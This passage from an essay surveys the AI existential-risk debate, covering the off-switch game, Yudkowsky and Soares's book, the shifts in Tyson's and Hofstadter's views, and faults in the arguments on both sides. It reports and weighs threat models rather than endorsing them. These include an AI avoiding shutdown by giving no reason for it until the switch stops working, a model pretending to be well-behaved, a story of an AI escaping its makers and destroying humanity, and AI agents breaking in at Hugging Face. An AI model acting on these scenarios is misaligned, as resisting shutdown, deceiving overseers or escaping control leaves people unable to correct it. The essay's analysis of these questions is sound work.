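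Yudkowsky made the related objection that a robot that defers in order to learn no longer has a reason to defer once it has learned all it can, even if its final view of what people want is wrong. Russell answers that designers should never let a machine rule out any possible human preference. That helps if designers can control what the machine considers possible. But today's developers train neural networks on examples and scores, and don't know how to install this kind of uncertainty and check that it is there.

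The off-switch game shows that a capable machine need not resist being turned off, which supports Tyson and Nye. But it also shows that someone has to build the machine in a particular way to get this result, which "just unplug it" leaves out.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They answered objections mainly with parables and analogies, and put many of the longer replies on a website. The middle of the book tells the story of an AI that escapes its makers and destroys humanity.

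AI safety writers answer the objection that people could switch off a dangerous AI by arguing that a capable system would give nobody a reason to do so until the switch no longer worked. If so, humanity would have to get alignment right the first time it built such a system.

People often ask how exactly a superintelligence would kill everyone. Some AI safety writers reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot tea will melt without knowing where each molecule will end up. The distinction is sound, but physicists know that ice melts because they have watched it happen many times, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

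On Tyson's 2026 panel, Soares imagined asking the engineers of a nuclear plant why they expected no meltdown, and being told that one team was trying to work out what was going on inside the reactor while another was measuring whether it was currently exploding. The first team stood for AI companies' research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and the second for their tests for dangerous abilities. The analogy describes those two kinds of work fairly but leaves out a third. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out to the same audience that developers also train models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Soares thinks this training won't hold in a much smarter system, but he has to argue for that separately.

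Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found it very clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Jacob Aron of New Scientist thought the case was appealing on the surface but had fatal flaws. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared its digressions to the talk of annoying college students on mushrooms. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk and takes the risk seriously, made a more useful criticism. She thought the claim that humanity gets only one chance depends on AI suddenly becoming far more powerful, and that the book barely argued for such a jump.

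Her point matters for the off switch because people can practise stopping AI systems' clumsy attempts to get around controls only if the systems' abilities grow gradually. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in 2026 was arguably an early example of such an attempt.

### What changed people's minds

Tyson stayed relaxed about AI for years after the StarTalk episode. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that at a technology conference in 2023, he accepted the need for some checks but dismissed the idea of AI overlords. By March 2026 he had changed his position. He closed the panel by saying "I have to agree with Nate [Soares]". He called superintelligence a lethal branch of AI that no one should build, and wanted every country to agree to this by treaty. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reports that the clip circulated widely.

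He didn't mention his earlier view or say why he had dropped it. He must have already known the standard reply about the off switch, since he had repeated it himself in 2015. In his closing remarks he recalled thinking that no computer would ever match people at chess, then being amazed by Siri, which no longer impresses anyone. This suggests AI's progress had impressed him, though by then he had also interviewed Hinton on his podcast.

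Tyson hasn't become pessimistic about AI in general. In March he wanted the rest of the technology to continue, and expected fear of mutual destruction to make governments negotiate, as it had in the Cold War. When a reporter asked him in September about warnings of extinction by the end of the decade, he acknowledged a risk of AI "taking us all over" and called for guardrails, but said that AI does more good than bad (TMZ, *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad*, 2026).

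Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, explained his change of mind more fully. He had spent decades arguing that AI programs were shallow. In June 2022 he published nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. A year later he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon far surpass humanity.

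Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind because he saw what the new AI systems could do, not because he heard a new argument. He had thought machines that could rival people were too far away to worry about. His former student Melanie Mitchell has described an earlier fear of his that AI would turn human beings into relics, so he wasn't a complete convert. He mainly changed his estimate of how soon it might happen.

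A study from the same period suggests that argument alone can do little to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical, to find out why they disagreed. They spent weeks reading and discussing each other's reasons. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The group was small, and its members were chosen because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

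Whether better AI should change a skeptic's mind depends on the original objection. Floridi disputed only step 1, the claim about capability, so whether he should change his mind depends almost entirely on evidence about what AI can do. Pinker's main objection was that a capable machine would have no reason to harm us, and a model's ability to prove theorems doesn't refute that. Hofstadter's alarm is likewise strong testimony about step 1, but he said much less about whether these machines would have bad goals.

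### Faults in the replies

Critics often complain about the proponents' tone. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, found the book by Yudkowsky and Soares condescending and said it failed to make a scientific case. Russell's headings have a milder form of the same fault. Calling an objection "denial" attributes it to the psychology of the person who raised it, but some of the people he put under that heading had reasons. Tegmark went further in 2018, when he told three panelists from technology companies that it is hard to get people to understand something if their salary depends on not understanding it. He may have been right about them, but Alexander objected to this kind of argument from motive when Chiang made it.

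A more serious charge is that the claims are unfalsifiable. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil made it against the book in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. They complained that the theory predicts nothing distinctive before the catastrophe, because its proponents count misbehavior by a model as evidence of misalignment but say that a well-behaved model may be pretending.

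Proponents who treat a model's bad behaviour as a warning must also count its good behaviour as evidence of safety, even if that evidence is weak. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned. You give it a 10% chance of failing a certain test, and a failure would raise your estimate to 70%. A pass must then lower your estimate to about 48%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the 50% you started with.

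The third fault is treating a critic's ignorance of the literature as an answer to the criticism. Some readers did this to Pinker, wrongly believing he didn't know about instrumental convergence. Even when a critic is unfamiliar with such ideas, as many of the least worried experts in Field's survey were, that doesn't show what is wrong with the objection. Some readers responded better to Hanania, a self-described novice, by explaining where his argument failed instead of telling him what to read.
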